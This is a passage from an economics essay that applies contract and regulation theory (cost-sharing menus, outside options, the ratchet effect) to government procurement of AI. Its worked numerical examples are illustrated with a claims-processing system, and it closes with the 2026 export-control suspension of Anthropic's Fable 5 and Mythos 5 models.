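where ψ'(e) is the trouble of saving one more dollar and ψ''(e) is how fast that trouble increases. The ablest developer makes the efficient effort and the others make less. The buyer can bring this about by varying how much of the recorded cost each developer bears.

Suppose that innate costs for a claims system are spread evenly between $2 million and $4 million, and that ψ(e) is e²/2, with money in millions. The efficient effort saves $1 million and imposes a burden on the developer equivalent to $500,000. The rule gives e = 3 − θ, which falls to zero at an innate cost of $3 million. The ablest developer, with an innate cost of $2 million, takes a fixed price of $2 million, spends $1 million and gains $500,000 net of the burden of its effort. One with an innate cost of $2.5 million takes a fee of $1.25 million plus half its recorded costs, and gains $125,000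 net. Each of these two developers prefers its own contract to the other's. Developers with innate costs of $3 million or more are reimbursed for their costs.

The buyer saves about $83,000 on average compared with reimbursing everyone, and the developers earn the same amount in rent. The split is equal because of how the burden of effort grows in this example, but Garrett proved that when innate costs are evenly spread, the buyer gets at least half of the efficiency gain for any ψ. The guaranteed share tends to be larger when costs cluster at the low end with a long tail of expensive firms, which Garrett says is the usual pattern in empirical studies of procurement.

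### What this would take in AI work

A cost-sharing contract needs a cost figure that both sides and a court accept. Most of the cost of AI work is computing and staff. Computing is easy to meter when the developer rents it, since the provider's invoices list hours and prices. It is harder when the developer owns its chips, or rents them from an investor that may charge it a special rate. Staff costs require timesheets, and the hours are hard to allocate because the same work often improves both the customer's system and the developer's own products.

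The largest cost may be what the developer spent on a general model before the tender opened. The developer will sell use of that model to thousands of other customers, so any share of the cost that it charges to the agency is arbitrary. The parties would have to leave that cost out of the contract or agree on a fixed charge for it in advance, and share only the cost of adapting and running the system. Federal buyers would also have to negotiate access to the developer's books wherever the exemption for commercial products applies.

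Developers can also inflate their costs. *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) studies a regulated firm that can pad its costs to raise its reimbursement, and finds that the best scheme tolerates some padding because this reduces the rents of low-cost firms. When auditing is costly, low-cost firms get a fixed price and only high-cost firms pad. An AI buyer would therefore need to audit mainly high-cost developers.

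The model assumes that the job is the same however much the developer saves, but under a fixed price a developer can also save by testing less or by switching to a smaller AI model that makes more mistakes. Fixed prices therefore suit AI work only where the buyer can measure quality as well as it measures cost. They also fit badly with projects whose requirements change along the way. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) explains that building contracts often reimburse costs because, when a project is complex, a complete design is expensive to write and a fixed price leads to costly renegotiation. A buyer commissioning a new kind of AI system is in a similar position, so it has reason to reimburse costs in the projects where they are hardest to audit.

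### How much a short menu gives up

The ideal menu has a different sharing rate for every innate cost, and few public buyers would want to administer that. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, studied a menu with only two items, a fixed price and full cost reimbursement. If innate costs are evenly spread, this menu secures at least three-quarters of the gain from the ideal one. In the example above, the buyer would offer a fixed price of $2 million or full reimbursement. A quarter of developers would take the fixed price, and the buyer would save $62,500 on average, compared with $83,000 under the ideal menu.

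The gain here is the saving compared with reimbursing every developer. In the example, even the ideal menu saves less than 3% of an average bill of $3 million, so choosing the two-item menu instead loses very little money. These amounts would be larger if effort could cut costs further.

The three-quarters result depends on how costs are distributed. Chu and Sappington (2007) found in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts* that the two-item menu does even better when low costs are more likely, but can do badly when high costs are more likely and the range is wide. In one case it secured less than 20% of the ideal gain, and in extreme cases almost none. A fixed price high enough to attract the many high-cost suppliers gives the few low-cost ones a windfall, so the buyer reimburses nearly everyone's costs instead.

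They replaced the fixed price with a fee plus a share of the recorded cost, and kept full reimbursement as the alternative. This pair of contracts always secured more than 73% of the ideal gain in the family of cost distributions they analysed, and more than 80% in the case where the fixed price secured less than 20%. Their simulations with bell-shaped distributions gave a similar result. In the claims example, the buyer would do best to reimburse a third of the recorded cost and pay a fee of about $1.56 million, saving an average of about $74,000.

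These calculations assume that the buyer knows how burdensome it is for suppliers to cut costs. Garrett showed that when the buyer doesn't know this, Rogerson's two-item menu of a fixed price and cost reimbursement minimises the most that the buyer can expect to pay, over all the ways in which suppliers might respond to incentives. Buyers of AI have little past experience of what developers can save, so their position is closer to this case than to the textbook one.

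Sometimes a buyer needs to offer only one contract. *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies* (Brown and Sappington, 2018) models how regulators could motivate electricity utilities to control the cost of local energy projects, and finds that letting the utility choose among cost-sharing rules typically gains very little over a single well-chosen rule.

### Water, buses and power lines

Contract records rarely show what the agent knew, so economists who estimate rents assume that the parties behave as the theory predicts and infer the costs that would explain their contracts. *An Econometric Analysis of the Asymmetric Information, Regulator-Utility Interaction* (Wolak, 1994), one of the earliest attempts, used data on water supply in California. It estimated one model in which the regulator could observe the utility's private information and another in which the regulator knew only how that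 information was distributed. The second model fit the observed costs and output better. It implied production costs that were noticeably but "not overwhelmingly" higher than with an informed regulator. The main loss fell on consumers, who got less water, as the theory predicts.

French city bus and tram contracts are a closer parallel to a government hiring a technology company, because the operators know far more about running the service than the officials who pay them. *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* (Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort, 2013) covers 136 contracts in 49 urban networks between 1987 and 2001, excluding Paris, Lyon, Marseille and cities that ran their own transport. Operating costs were on average twice what passengers paid, so the operators depended on subsidies. The authorities used only fixed-price and cost-plus contracts, the two items in Rogerson's menu, and fixed-price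 contracts made up 55.5% of the cases.

The choices fit the idea that operators sort themselves by cost. Of 20 changes from one type of contract to the other, 17 were from cost-plus to fixed price. After controlling for network and fleet size, operators that made this switch received subsidies 40.9% higher than those that had been on fixed prices all along. In the model, the most efficient operators take a fixed price from the start. Those with middling costs start on cost-plus, from which the authority learns that they are not among the most efficient, and it later offers them a better price.

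Gagnepain and colleagues estimated an average innate cost of €14 million to €15 million. Their model explained the choice of contract better than a standard statistical model based on the operators' characteristics. But they saw only the contract each operator accepted, so they had to infer the price of the one it rejected from other networks. Their conclusions about rent depend on that inference and on the assumption that authorities offered the best menu they could.

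The researchers also simulated what would happen if authorities could commit to longer contracts. Taxpayers would pay €8 million more, and operators' rents would rise by about €8.2 million. The researchers suggest this is why operators lobby for longer terms. As in Baron and Myerson's formula, an authority that gives more weight to profit is less concerned about rent, and right-wing councils appeared to give operators' profits more weight than left-wing ones did.

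Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has used an explicit menu. It sets what regional electricity networks may spend over several years, and the companies have an incentive to exaggerate their needs. *British Gas Trading Limited* (Competition and Markets Authority, 2015), a decision on an appeal by an energy supplier, describes the menu. Each company submitted a spending forecast, and its allowance was a weighted average, with three-quarters of the weight on Ofgem's own estimate of efficient spending and a quarter on the forecast. How the forecast compared with Ofgem's estimate also determined an upfront reward or penalty and the share of any saving that the company could keep, which ranged from 65% for the lowest forecasts to 45% for the highest.

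Suppose Ofgem estimated that a company needed £100 million, and the company privately agreed. If it asked for £130 million, its allowance would be £107.5 million. It would spend £100 million and keep 45% of the difference, about £3.4 million, but the upfront penalty for such a high forecast was £3.9 million, so it would lose money overall. An honest forecast of £100 million would have earned it £1.7 million. Ofgem didn't know what each company expected to spend, but it set the rewards so that an accurate forecast always paid best. A forecast of £105 million would still have earned £1.6 million, though, so small exaggerations cost the company almost nothing.

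In the price control that started in 2015, all five company groups subject to the menu forecast higher costs than Ofgem thought efficient, by between 3.8% and 13.4%. Each stood to lose between £9.5 million and £345 million if it spent what it had forecast. This might mean the menu failed to stop them from inflating their forecasts, or that Ofgem's estimates were too low. UK Power Networks, which had the largest gap, said much of it came from information that became available to Ofgem later and from other points on which Ofgem took a different view. The groups had also cut £743 million from their earlier plans, but the menu was only one of the pressures on them.

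After the companies submitted their forecasts, Ofgem tightened its own cost estimates and found that no company would earn a reward. It then changed its terms, moving the break-even point from 100% of its estimate to 102.9%, which it calculated would cost consumers about £290 million. British Gas argued that a change made after the companies had submitted their plans could not have improved those plans, and would teach companies to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would stop providing good information if it never paid a reward. According to the economics consultancy Oxera (2020), Ofgem proposed a "confidence-dependent incentive rate" for the next price control, along with a separate reward for ambitious, high-quality business plans.

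None of these studies concerns AI, and their methods would be hard to apply to it. The French researchers had fifteen years of subsidy records from cities buying much the same service, and Ofgem could compare fourteen regional networks that do the same job. Public contracts for AI are newer and vary widely in the work they cover, and the buyer often has no record of what that work cost.

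## When asking for less than the efficient amount is optimal, and when it is not

The agency does best with a menu that has the less able developer handle four kinds of form, although six would be efficient, and leaves the more able one a rent of 8. This result assumes that the developer knows its costs before it signs, has no rival, earns nothing if it refuses, and differs from other developers only in its unit cost. It also assumes that the agency gives no weight to the developer's profit and knows the odds of meeting each type. Several of these assumptions fit AI companies badly. Changing them can shrink or remove the distortion, or reverse it so that the buyer orders more work than is efficient.

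### Signing before anyone knows the cost

A lab may agree to build a system before it knows how hard the job will be. Suppose the developer of the claims software signs at that stage and, like the agency, thinks unit costs of 2 and 4 are equally likely. Suppose also that it is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average profit.

The agency can then promise the developer the full value of its work, 10q − q²/2, less a fixed fee of 25, which comes to 23 for eight kinds of form or 17 for six. The developer now gets the whole value of each extra kind and bears the whole cost, so it chooses the efficient amount once it learns its costs. If it turns out to be more able, it does eight kinds and gains 7. If it turns out to be less able, it does six and loses 7. It breaks even on average, so it is willing to sign. The agency gets 25 either way, as much as it would expect with full information.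 Laffont and Martimort describe this as selling the benefit of the relationship to the agent.

The difficulty is that a less able developer has to accept a loss of 7, or $700,000, after learning that the job is expensive. Paying 22 for eight kinds and 18 for six would reduce the loss to 6. The agency can't reduce it further, because an abler developer would take the smaller job unless it earned at least 12 more than a less able one. If the developer can walk away once it knows its costs, the agency has to let each type at least break even, and the original menu is again its best option. A legal cap that rules out losses has the same effect, at least when the agency has no test results to use.

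A risk-averse developer will also want compensation for the chance of a loss. The agency can reduce this compensation by including fewer kinds of form in the smaller contract, since each kind widens the gap between the two types' profits by 2. If the developer would pay about 2.5 to avoid tossing a coin for 7, and its attitude to risk doesn't change with its wealth, the agency asks the less able type for five kinds. If the developer is more risk-averse, the number falls towards four.

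These conditions describe research funding better than procurement. Neither a lab nor its backers can be sure how next year's training run will turn out, and a large technology company can absorb a loss on one project. But a start-up may be unable to pay for a failure, and a lab that raises money halfway through a training programme already knows things that its backers don't. In procurement, a vendor bidding to adapt a finished model usually has a fair idea of the cost.

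### Rival bidders

Suppose two developers bid for the claims software, and each has an independent one-half chance of being abler. The agency hires an abler developer if there is one and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of hiring an abler developer is then three-quarters, compared with one-half when only one developer bids.

Competition also reduces the rent. A lone abler developer can earn a rent of 8 by posing as less able. If it has a rival, a developer that poses this way never beats an abler rival and beats a less able one only half the time. It therefore has a one-quarter chance of earning the 8, which makes posing worth 2 on average. The agency can match that by paying an abler winner 20 for eight kinds of form if the rival is less able, and 16 if the rival is abler too. The agency's expected payoff is then 26, compared with 20 from a single bidder and 25 from one developer whose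 costs it knew. A third bidder would raise it to 29.

In *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1987) studied firms that can also invest in cutting their costs. They found that the best auction can likewise set the winner's terms from the two best bids, so that no firm has to guess what its rivals will do.

A less able winner still does only four kinds of form. Adding a fifth kind to the smaller contract helps the agency only when both bidders are less able, which happens in a quarter of cases instead of half. But the fifth kind also adds only half as much to the expected rent, so the agency still stops at four. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) shows that this holds for any number of risk-neutral bidders with independent costs. *Awarding Monopoly Franchises* (Riordan and Sappington, 1987) obtained a similar result for firms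 that learn their exact costs only after winning. In that model, the distortion for a given bid and cost does not depend on the number of bidders, but expected profits fall as more firms compete.

A second bidder is worth more to the agency than a well-designed menu. With two bidders, the agency gets 25.5 by simply asking the developer it hires for the efficient amount, whereas the best menu with one bidder gives it 20. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions versus Negotiations*, made a comparable point about selling a company. When bidders' private information is independent, a simple auction earns more than the best possible negotiation with one fewer bidder.

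A rival whose costs the agency knows can be useful even if it is expensive. Suppose ordinary contractors could adapt a freely available model to the job for 5 per kind of form, which is more than the less able developer's true cost of 4 but less than its virtual cost of 6. The agency does best to offer the developer eight kinds for 16 and, if the developer refuses, to buy five kinds from a contractor for 25. An abler developer accepts and earns no rent, because it has no smaller contract to take instead. The agency's expected payoff is 22.25. Armstrong and Sappington derive the same rule for a regulated firm that faces unregulated competitors.

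Competition between frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, is probably weaker than this. Only a handful can bid for the hardest jobs, and they use similar chips and published research, so a job that is easy for one is probably easy for the others. Similar costs need not hurt the buyer, who can penalise a supplier that reports high costs when a similar one reports low costs. But the buyer has to be willing to turn bidders away. If the four AI companies that signed with the Defense Department in July 2025 expected it to choose them all, they had little reason to compete on price.

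### A developer with better offers elsewhere

A frontier lab that turns down a government contract can put the same engineers and computing power to work for someone else. Suppose the abler developer could earn w elsewhere, while the less able one could still earn nothing. The agency's best menu then changes with w:

| Abler developer's earnings elsewhere (w) | Abler developer's contract | Less able developer's contract | Agency's expected payoff |
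|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 8 for 24 | 4 for 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 for 26 | 5 for 20 | 19.75 |
| 14 | 8 for 30 | 6 for 24 | 18 |
| 18 | 9 for 36 | 6 for 24 | 15.75 |
| 24 | 10 for 44 | 6 for 28 | 10 |

When w is 8 or less, the original menu already leaves the abler developer enough. At w = 10, the agency must leave it 10 whatever the smaller contract contains, so limiting that contract to four kinds no longer saves anything. The agency raises the smaller contract to five kinds, where the abler developer would earn exactly 10 by posing as less able.

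Between 12 and 16 there is no distortion. The abler developer earns more from its own contract than it would by posing as less able, and a less able developer would lose money on eight kinds. The agency does as well as if it knew the developer's costs.

At w = 18, the less able developer has a reason to pose as the abler one. The agency would have to pay 34 to attract the abler developer to an eight-kind contract, and a less able developer could do that work for 32 and keep 2. So the agency asks for a ninth kind of form and pays 2 more. The ninth kind is worth only 1.5 to the agency, but it costs a less able developer 4, which removes its profit. The abler developer therefore does more than the efficient amount. At w = 24, it does ten kinds, and the less able developer still earns a rent of 4. Once w passes 25, the agency does better to give up on hiring the abler developer and offer only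 a contract for six kinds at 24.

Economists call these opposing temptations countervailing incentives, a term Tracy Lewis and David Sappington coined in 1989. In their model, a regulated firm with low unit costs has high fixed costs, so a firm that exaggerates its unit costs has to understate its fixed costs. Armstrong and Sappington show that this can let the regulator do as well as if it knew the firm's costs. In the claims example, the agency could buy the efficient amounts without paying any rent if the abler developer also had to spend between 12 and 16 on dedicated secure servers. Money the developer has already spent on training does not count, because the developer would not recover it by refusing the contract.

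When there are many types of developer, both more and less efficient developers may want to imitate those in the middle. Lewis and Sappington found that a group of middle types then gets the same contract. According to Laffont and Martimort, Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in 1995 that this pooling came from the assumed relationship between fixed and unit costs, and that each type can have its own contract under a different assumption. In *Participation constraints in adverse selection models* (2000), Jullien studied more general ways that outside options can depend on type. He found that rent need not rise steadily with ability, and that middle types may earn no rent or get no contract. Countervailing incentives can also arise when agents are suited to different work, as in *Screening with Product Mismatch* (2026).

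Whether the agency should ask for less than the efficient amount depends on the gap between the two types' outside options. If both types could earn the same amount elsewhere, the agency would have to pay both more, but it would ask for the same amounts as before as long as it still wanted to hire both. For AI labs, the gap is probably large, since investors have floated far higher valuations for Anthropic than weaker developers get. A buyer in this position has little reason to order less than the efficient amount from weaker developers, and may even order more than the efficient amount from a leading lab.

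A regulator has a similar problem if a lab can leave the country. Laffont and Martimort consider a firm that could move its assets abroad and sell at the world price, and find that the regulator then asks each type for the efficient amount. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) studies delegation, in which a principal limits what an agent may do. Under its assumptions, the principal allows more discretion when the agent has better outside options.

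Suppose the agency doesn't know what other offers a developer has, and either type's outside option is equally likely to lie anywhere between about −3.5 and 3.5. Under Laffont and Martimort's analysis, the agency raises the less able developer's margin to about 2.1, and one in five still refuses. Because some less able developers drop out, abler ones make up a larger share of those the agency hires, so it cuts the smaller contract to three and a half kinds.

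### A buyer that shares in the profit

A buyer that gives weight to the developer's profit distorts the contract less, as in Baron and Myerson's model. Owning shares in the developer has the same effect. A cloud company that owned half of a developer would get back half of any rent it paid, so it would ask the less able type for five kinds of form instead of four. Armstrong and Sappington suggest that a regulator may give profit a low weight because many of the shareholders live elsewhere. By that reasoning, a country that hosts frontier labs should distort their contracts less than a country that buys from them.

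A regulator that gives profit full weight does not need to know the odds. It can promise the firm a payment equal to the total value of its output to consumers, and the firm will choose the efficient amount. Armstrong and Sappington trace this idea to Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat (1979). But the firm then keeps the entire surplus, which in the claims example is 32 for an abler developer and 18 for a less able one.

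Even a government that cares equally about developers and taxpayers may want to limit rent, because taxes discourage productive activity. Armstrong and Sappington cite Laffont's suggestion that raising a dollar in a developed country costs taxpayers about $1.30. At that rate, such a government would ask the less able type for 4.8 kinds of form if it knew the developer's costs, and 4.2 if it didn't.

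### When the cheaper developer is not always the better one

The basic menu relies on the single-crossing condition, which requires the more capable developer to have the lower cost for every extra unit, however much it already does. Suppose instead that one type is a small lab with an excellent model and little computing power. It can handle four kinds of form at a cost of 2 each, but each additional kind costs 6 because it has to rent computing capacity. The other type is an ordinary developer whose cost is always 4 per kind. The efficient amounts are four kinds for the small lab and six for the ordinary developer.

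If the agency offered to cover only each developer's costs, paying 8 for four kinds and 24 for six, the small lab could take the larger contract, do the work for 20 and keep 4. Shrinking that contract would make things worse, because the small lab has its greatest cost advantage at four kinds. The agency should instead enlarge it to eight kinds for 32, which is what eight kinds would cost either developer, so the small lab would gain nothing by taking it. The ordinary developer then does two more kinds than is efficient, but the agency's expected payoff is 20, compared with 19 if it had kept the efficient amounts and paid the rent.

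Laffont and Martimort warn that when single crossing fails, economists have to consider every combination of binding constraints and soon need numerical methods. *Screening with Discrete Types and Discrete Contracts* (2025) finds that when costs are not proportional to output, the most able type may do more than the efficient amount, which cannot happen in its model with proportional costs.

A developer may also be cheap because it does worse work. Suppose the cheaper developer tests its software less, so each kind of form is worth 6 more to the agency when the careful, costlier developer handles it. The agency would like eight kinds from the cheaper developer and twelve from the careful one. But any payment that covered the careful developer's costs for twelve kinds would attract the cheaper one too. The agency's best choice is a single contract of nine kinds for 36, so it learns nothing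 about which developer it has hired. Roger Guesnerie and Laffont called this "non-responsiveness".

A regulator could easily want the most safety work from the developers for whom it costs the most, since a model may be expensive to make safe because it is dangerous. A menu of contracts would have to ask those developers for no more than it asks of the others, so a uniform standard may be the best available rule.

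### Several kinds of ability

A developer can be good at reading forms and poor at answering telephone calls, so its cost has to be described separately for each job. Suppose the agency wants both jobs done and values each at 10q − q²/2. A developer's unit cost in each job is 2 or 4 with equal probability, independently of its cost in the other.

If the agency offered the original menu separately for each job, its expected total payoff would be 40. In a model of this kind, which Laffont and Martimort analyse, it can raise this to 40.5 by linking the two jobs. A developer does eight units of any job it is good at. One that is weak at a single job does five units of that job, and one that is weak at both does three of each. The agency reduces the work most for developers weak at both jobs, because their contract affects the rents of the other three-quarters of developers.

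The best menu becomes simpler when the two abilities usually go together. Suppose as many developers are good at both jobs as are weak at both. If fewer than a third are good at only one, the agency asks for four units of any job that a developer is weak at, just as it would with two separate menus. AI developers may be close to this case, since a strong general-purpose model tends to be good at many jobs. But the abilities to build a powerful model and to make it safe may be less closely linked, and Laffont and Martimort note that negative correlation makes the problem more complex.

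If costs vary over a range in both jobs, the agency always does best to turn some developers away, a result that Laffont and Martimort credit to Mark Armstrong (1996). With only one job and unit costs spread evenly between 2 and 4, cutting every payment by 0.1 would lead about 1.25% of developers to refuse, and the lost work would be worth about 0.2 on average, more than the agency saved. With two jobs, only developers with costs very close to 4 in both would refuse the same cut. They make up fewer than one in 10,000, so the agency would save 0.1 on almost everyone and lose almost no work. Jean-Charles Rochet and Philippe Choné (1998) found that models of this kind always involve some pooling.

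Buying many different jobs from one developer can help the agency, because differences in cost tend to average out. Suppose there were 100 jobs with independent costs, and the agency offered to pay their full value less a fee of 23.5 per job. About 98% of developers would accept, and the agency would get about 23 per job, compared with 20 from separate menus. Armstrong showed that such simple contracts come close to the efficient outcome when there are many products. The method works less well for a general-purpose model, because its costs in different jobs are related.

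### When effort is hidden too

The buyer may be unable to observe the developer's effort or costs, and unable to make the developer bear a loss if the project fails. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021) show in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* that the best offer can then be a single contract. In their model, this is always true if the project can only succeed or fail. Suppose a buyer offers several contracts, each with a different bonus for success and a different fixed payment. If it keeps only the contract with the largest bonus, developers work harder and can no longer choose whichever contract pays them most for the effort they intend to make. They all still take part, because none can lose money. Gottlieb and Moreira suggest that this helps to explain why menus of contracts are rare in procurement.

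Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, keep the usual choice of quantity but also let the seller exert effort that may reduce a fixed cost. The most efficient sellers get the standard contract. The others produce more than in the standard model, because the buyer has to leave them some profit anyway to motivate effort, which makes cutting their output less useful.

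### A buyer that does not know the odds

A buyer of AI may have no sound basis for judging how many developers are able. Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, study a regulator that does not know how likely different costs or levels of demand are. The regulator tries to minimise its largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what it gets and what it would have got with full information.

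To apply the same criterion to the claims example, suppose the agency knows the two possible costs but not their probabilities. If the smaller contract covers four kinds of form, the agency's regret is 8 when the developer is abler and 2 when it is less able. Cutting that contract to about 2.7 kinds makes the regret about 5.4 in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case regret such a menu can achieve. Here, not knowing the probabilities makes the distortion larger than it would be if the agency thought the two costs equally likely.

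The best policy in Guo and Shmaya's model depends on how much the regulator values profit. If it cares only about consumers, it caps the firm's average revenue, which it can do with a price cap and without paying the firm. If it values profit as much as consumer surplus, it subsidises each unit and caps the total subsidy. If it values profit somewhat less, it combines all three measures. Most AI regulators cannot pay subsidies, so the price cap is the most practical option, although price is rarely what they want to control.

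### Which conditions fit frontier labs

The evidence on most of these conditions is indirect, so the last column of the table is a judgement about plausibility.

| Condition | Effect on the amount of work | Does it plausibly hold for frontier labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer signs before it knows its costs and can bear a loss | No distortion | Sometimes, in long-term research funding; rarely in procurement |
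| Several independent bidders | Less able winner's job stays too small, but rents fall | Only partly, since labs are few and their costs are probably related |
| Abler developer has much better offers elsewhere | Distortion shrinks, disappears, then turns upward for the abler developer | Yes, for the leading labs |
| Buyer values the developer's profit | Downward distortion shrinks | Yes, for shareholders and home governments |
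| Abler developer loses its cost advantage at scale | Can turn upward for the other developer | Possibly, where computing power is scarce |
| Costlier developer's work is worth much more | Same contract for everyone | Possibly, especially in safety work |
| Several separate abilities | Downward, most sharply for developers weak at everything | Partly; skills at different tasks probably go together |
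| Hidden effort and limited losses | Smaller distortion, or a single contract | Yes for start-ups, less so for large technology companies |
| Buyer does not know the odds | Downward; larger than at equal odds in the example | Yes, since buyers have few comparable contracts to learn from |

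## Why developers hide ability when contracts are renewed

The agency's contract has so far covered a single job. In practice the agency will want the claims software maintained and extended, so it will probably deal with the same developer again. A developer that took the large contract has shown that its costs are low, so the agency can offer it less money next time. A developer that foresees this has a reason to hide its ability. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the mechanism that turns in only one direction.

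The idea comes from central planning, where planners tended to demand more from a factory after a good year, so managers avoided producing too much. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modelled a planner who revises a firm's incentives after seeing its output and cannot commit to the revisions in advance.

### Two years of the claims contract

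Suppose the agency buys the software one year at a time, for two years. The work has the same value each year, the developer's costs stay the same, and neither side discounts the future. The agency cannot promise in the first year what it will offer in the second, and the developer is free to leave after one year.

If the agency offers its usual menu in the first year and each type of developer takes the contract meant for it, the agency knows the developer's costs by the second year. It then offers the efficient amount of work at cost, which is eight kinds of form for 16 if the developer is abler and six for 24 if it is less able. An abler developer therefore earns 8 in the first year and nothing in the second. It does better to hide its ability by taking the small contract, because it still earns 8 in the first year, and the agency then offers it six kinds for 24, on which it earns 12.

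To persuade the abler developer not to hide its ability, the agency would have to pay it 20 above its costs in the first year, so the large contract would be eight kinds for 36. But a less able developer could do that work for 32, keep 4, and turn down the next year's offer of eight kinds for 16. Economists call this "take the money and run". Both types are therefore tempted by the wrong contract, whereas only the abler developer was in the one-year problem.

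The agency could give up on learning the developer's costs in the first year. It would offer everyone six kinds for 24, which yields 18, and then offer the usual menu in the second year, which yields 20. Its total payoff would be 38.

The agency can do slightly better by making the two first-year contracts more different. Each extra kind of form costs the less able developer 2 more than it costs the abler one, so the less able developer won't take the larger contract if the two differ by at least six kinds. The agency's best choice is to offer nine kinds for 36 or three for 12. The less able developer would only break even on nine. The abler one earns 18 in the first year, as much as it would earn over two years by hiding its ability. The agency's total is then 38.5, although neither type does the efficient amount of work in the first year.

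Whether separation or pooling is better depends on how much business is still to come. If the second contract ran for eight months or less, the usual jobs of eight and four kinds would still separate the types, as long as the agency paid more for the larger job. If it ran for fifteen months, pooling would beat separation by 43 to about 42.2. The common practice of buying AI through a small pilot and then a large roll-out is therefore a poor way to find out what the work costs the developer, though it may show whether the software works.

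### When abilities differ only slightly

In the 1983 version of their paper, Freixas and colleagues let the planner pay a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. A productive firm that hides its ability loses some of its bonus this year in exchange for easier terms next year. Depending on which matters more, it hides its ability, reveals it, or hides it some of the time. A higher bonus usually makes hiding more expensive, and when it does, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as the best bonus in a one-year contract, because the planner benefits from learning early what the firm can do.

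Hiding is much harder to prevent when developers' abilities vary continuously. If the agency offered the price list it would use when every cost between 2 and 4 is equally likely, a developer with a cost of 3 could do slightly less work, as if its cost were 3.01. The developer would lose about $10 in the first year, because this amount of work is still close to its most profitable one. In the second year the agency would pay it as though its cost were 3.01, and the developer would gain about $7,000. If the agency raised first-year payments enough to prevent this, slightly less able developers would take the better contracts and leave after the first year.

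In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985, published in *Econometrica* in 1988), Laffont and Tirole added a second year to their model of a buyer that sees only recorded costs. They proved that if developers can have any innate cost within a range, and the buyer cannot commit itself for the second year, no first-year scheme can get every type of developer to reveal its innate cost. When innate costs differ only a little, the buyer does best to set nearly everyone the same cost target, unless it uses a complicated scheme that Laffont and Tirole thought impractical. The least efficient developers then work harder than is efficient, because the buyer sets a demanding target to stop the most efficient ones from coasting.

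The buyer can still sort developers into a few broad groups, but the targets have to be far apart. In the earlier cost-sharing example, where innate costs ran from $2 million to $4 million, any two targets would have to differ by at least $1 million. The buyer can no longer offer the finely graded menu of sharing rates.

### What a promise is worth

An agency that could commit to both years' contracts in advance would offer the one-year menu twice, a result that Laffont and Tirole credit to David Baron and David Besanko (1984), among others. It would gain nothing by varying the amounts between years, because buying each developer's average amount in both years would be worth more to it. The abler developer would earn 8 each year and the agency would get 40 in total. But after learning the developer's costs, the agency would have to go a whole year without improving the small contract or worsening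 the large one.

Many real contracts, such as a two-year contract that a court will enforce, bind both sides but can be changed if both agree. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their investment agreement this way in 2025. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* finds that an insurer and a firm in this position are worse off from the start because they expect to remove a distortion later. The same would be true of the agency.

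If the agency signs a two-year contract on its usual menu, a more able developer may expect the small contract to grow from four kinds of form to six in the second year. It can then earn 20 over the two years by hiding its ability and taking the small contract, compared with 16 by taking the larger one. To get it to take the larger contract, the agency has to promise it 20, for example by paying 26 a year for eight kinds. A less able developer would not accept this offer, because eight kinds cost it 32 a year.

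The agency gets a total of 39, more than it would from yearly contracts, because it can spread the abler developer's reward over two years. With yearly contracts it had to pay the whole reward in the first year, which attracted the less able developer too. The table gives the payment after each amount of work, with the abler developer's contract first.

| Agency's position | First year | Second year | Abler developer's total profit | Agency's total payoff |
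|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the costs | 8 for 16; 6 for 24 | 8 for 16; 6 for 24 | 0 | 50 |
| Commits for both years | 8 for 24; 4 for 16 | 8 for 24; 4 for 16 | 16 | 40 |
| Two-year contract, open to renegotiation | 8 for 26; 4 for 16 | 8 for 26; 6 for 24 | 20 | 39 |
| Yearly contracts, separating types | 9 for 36; 3 for 12 | 8 for 16; 6 for 24 | 18 | 38.5 |
| Yearly contracts, pooling types | 6 for 24 | 8 for 24; 4 for 16 | 20 | 38 |

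The abler developer earns more in every case where the agency cannot fully commit. The agency loses at most 2 out of 40 in this example, so an agency with other reasons to avoid a long contract would lose little by doing so.

Laffont and Tirole give two reasons why commitment is often impossible. One government cannot bind the next. The parties may also be unable to describe future tasks or technologies in a contract, even though a firm that handles today's tasks well will probably handle those well too. Both reasons apply when governments buy AI. Few agencies could have specified two years ago what they would want from a model today.

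However, rapid change also makes past performance less informative. If a developer's costs changed completely each year, revealing one year's costs would not hurt it the next, and the ratchet effect would disappear. If the developer could also bear a loss, an agency that could commit would get 45, because the two could agree the second year's terms before either knew that year's costs. AI developers probably fall between the two extremes. Each year's model is new, but the company that trains it keeps most of its staff, data and computing power.

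### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also toughen its terms once it knows what a developer can do. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government issued an export control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both for everyone.

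Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that the Commerce Department's letter lifting the controls listed steps Anthropic had agreed to take, such as working with the government on standards for future models. The department also reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. This promise burdens a lab more if it keeps improving than if it falls behind.

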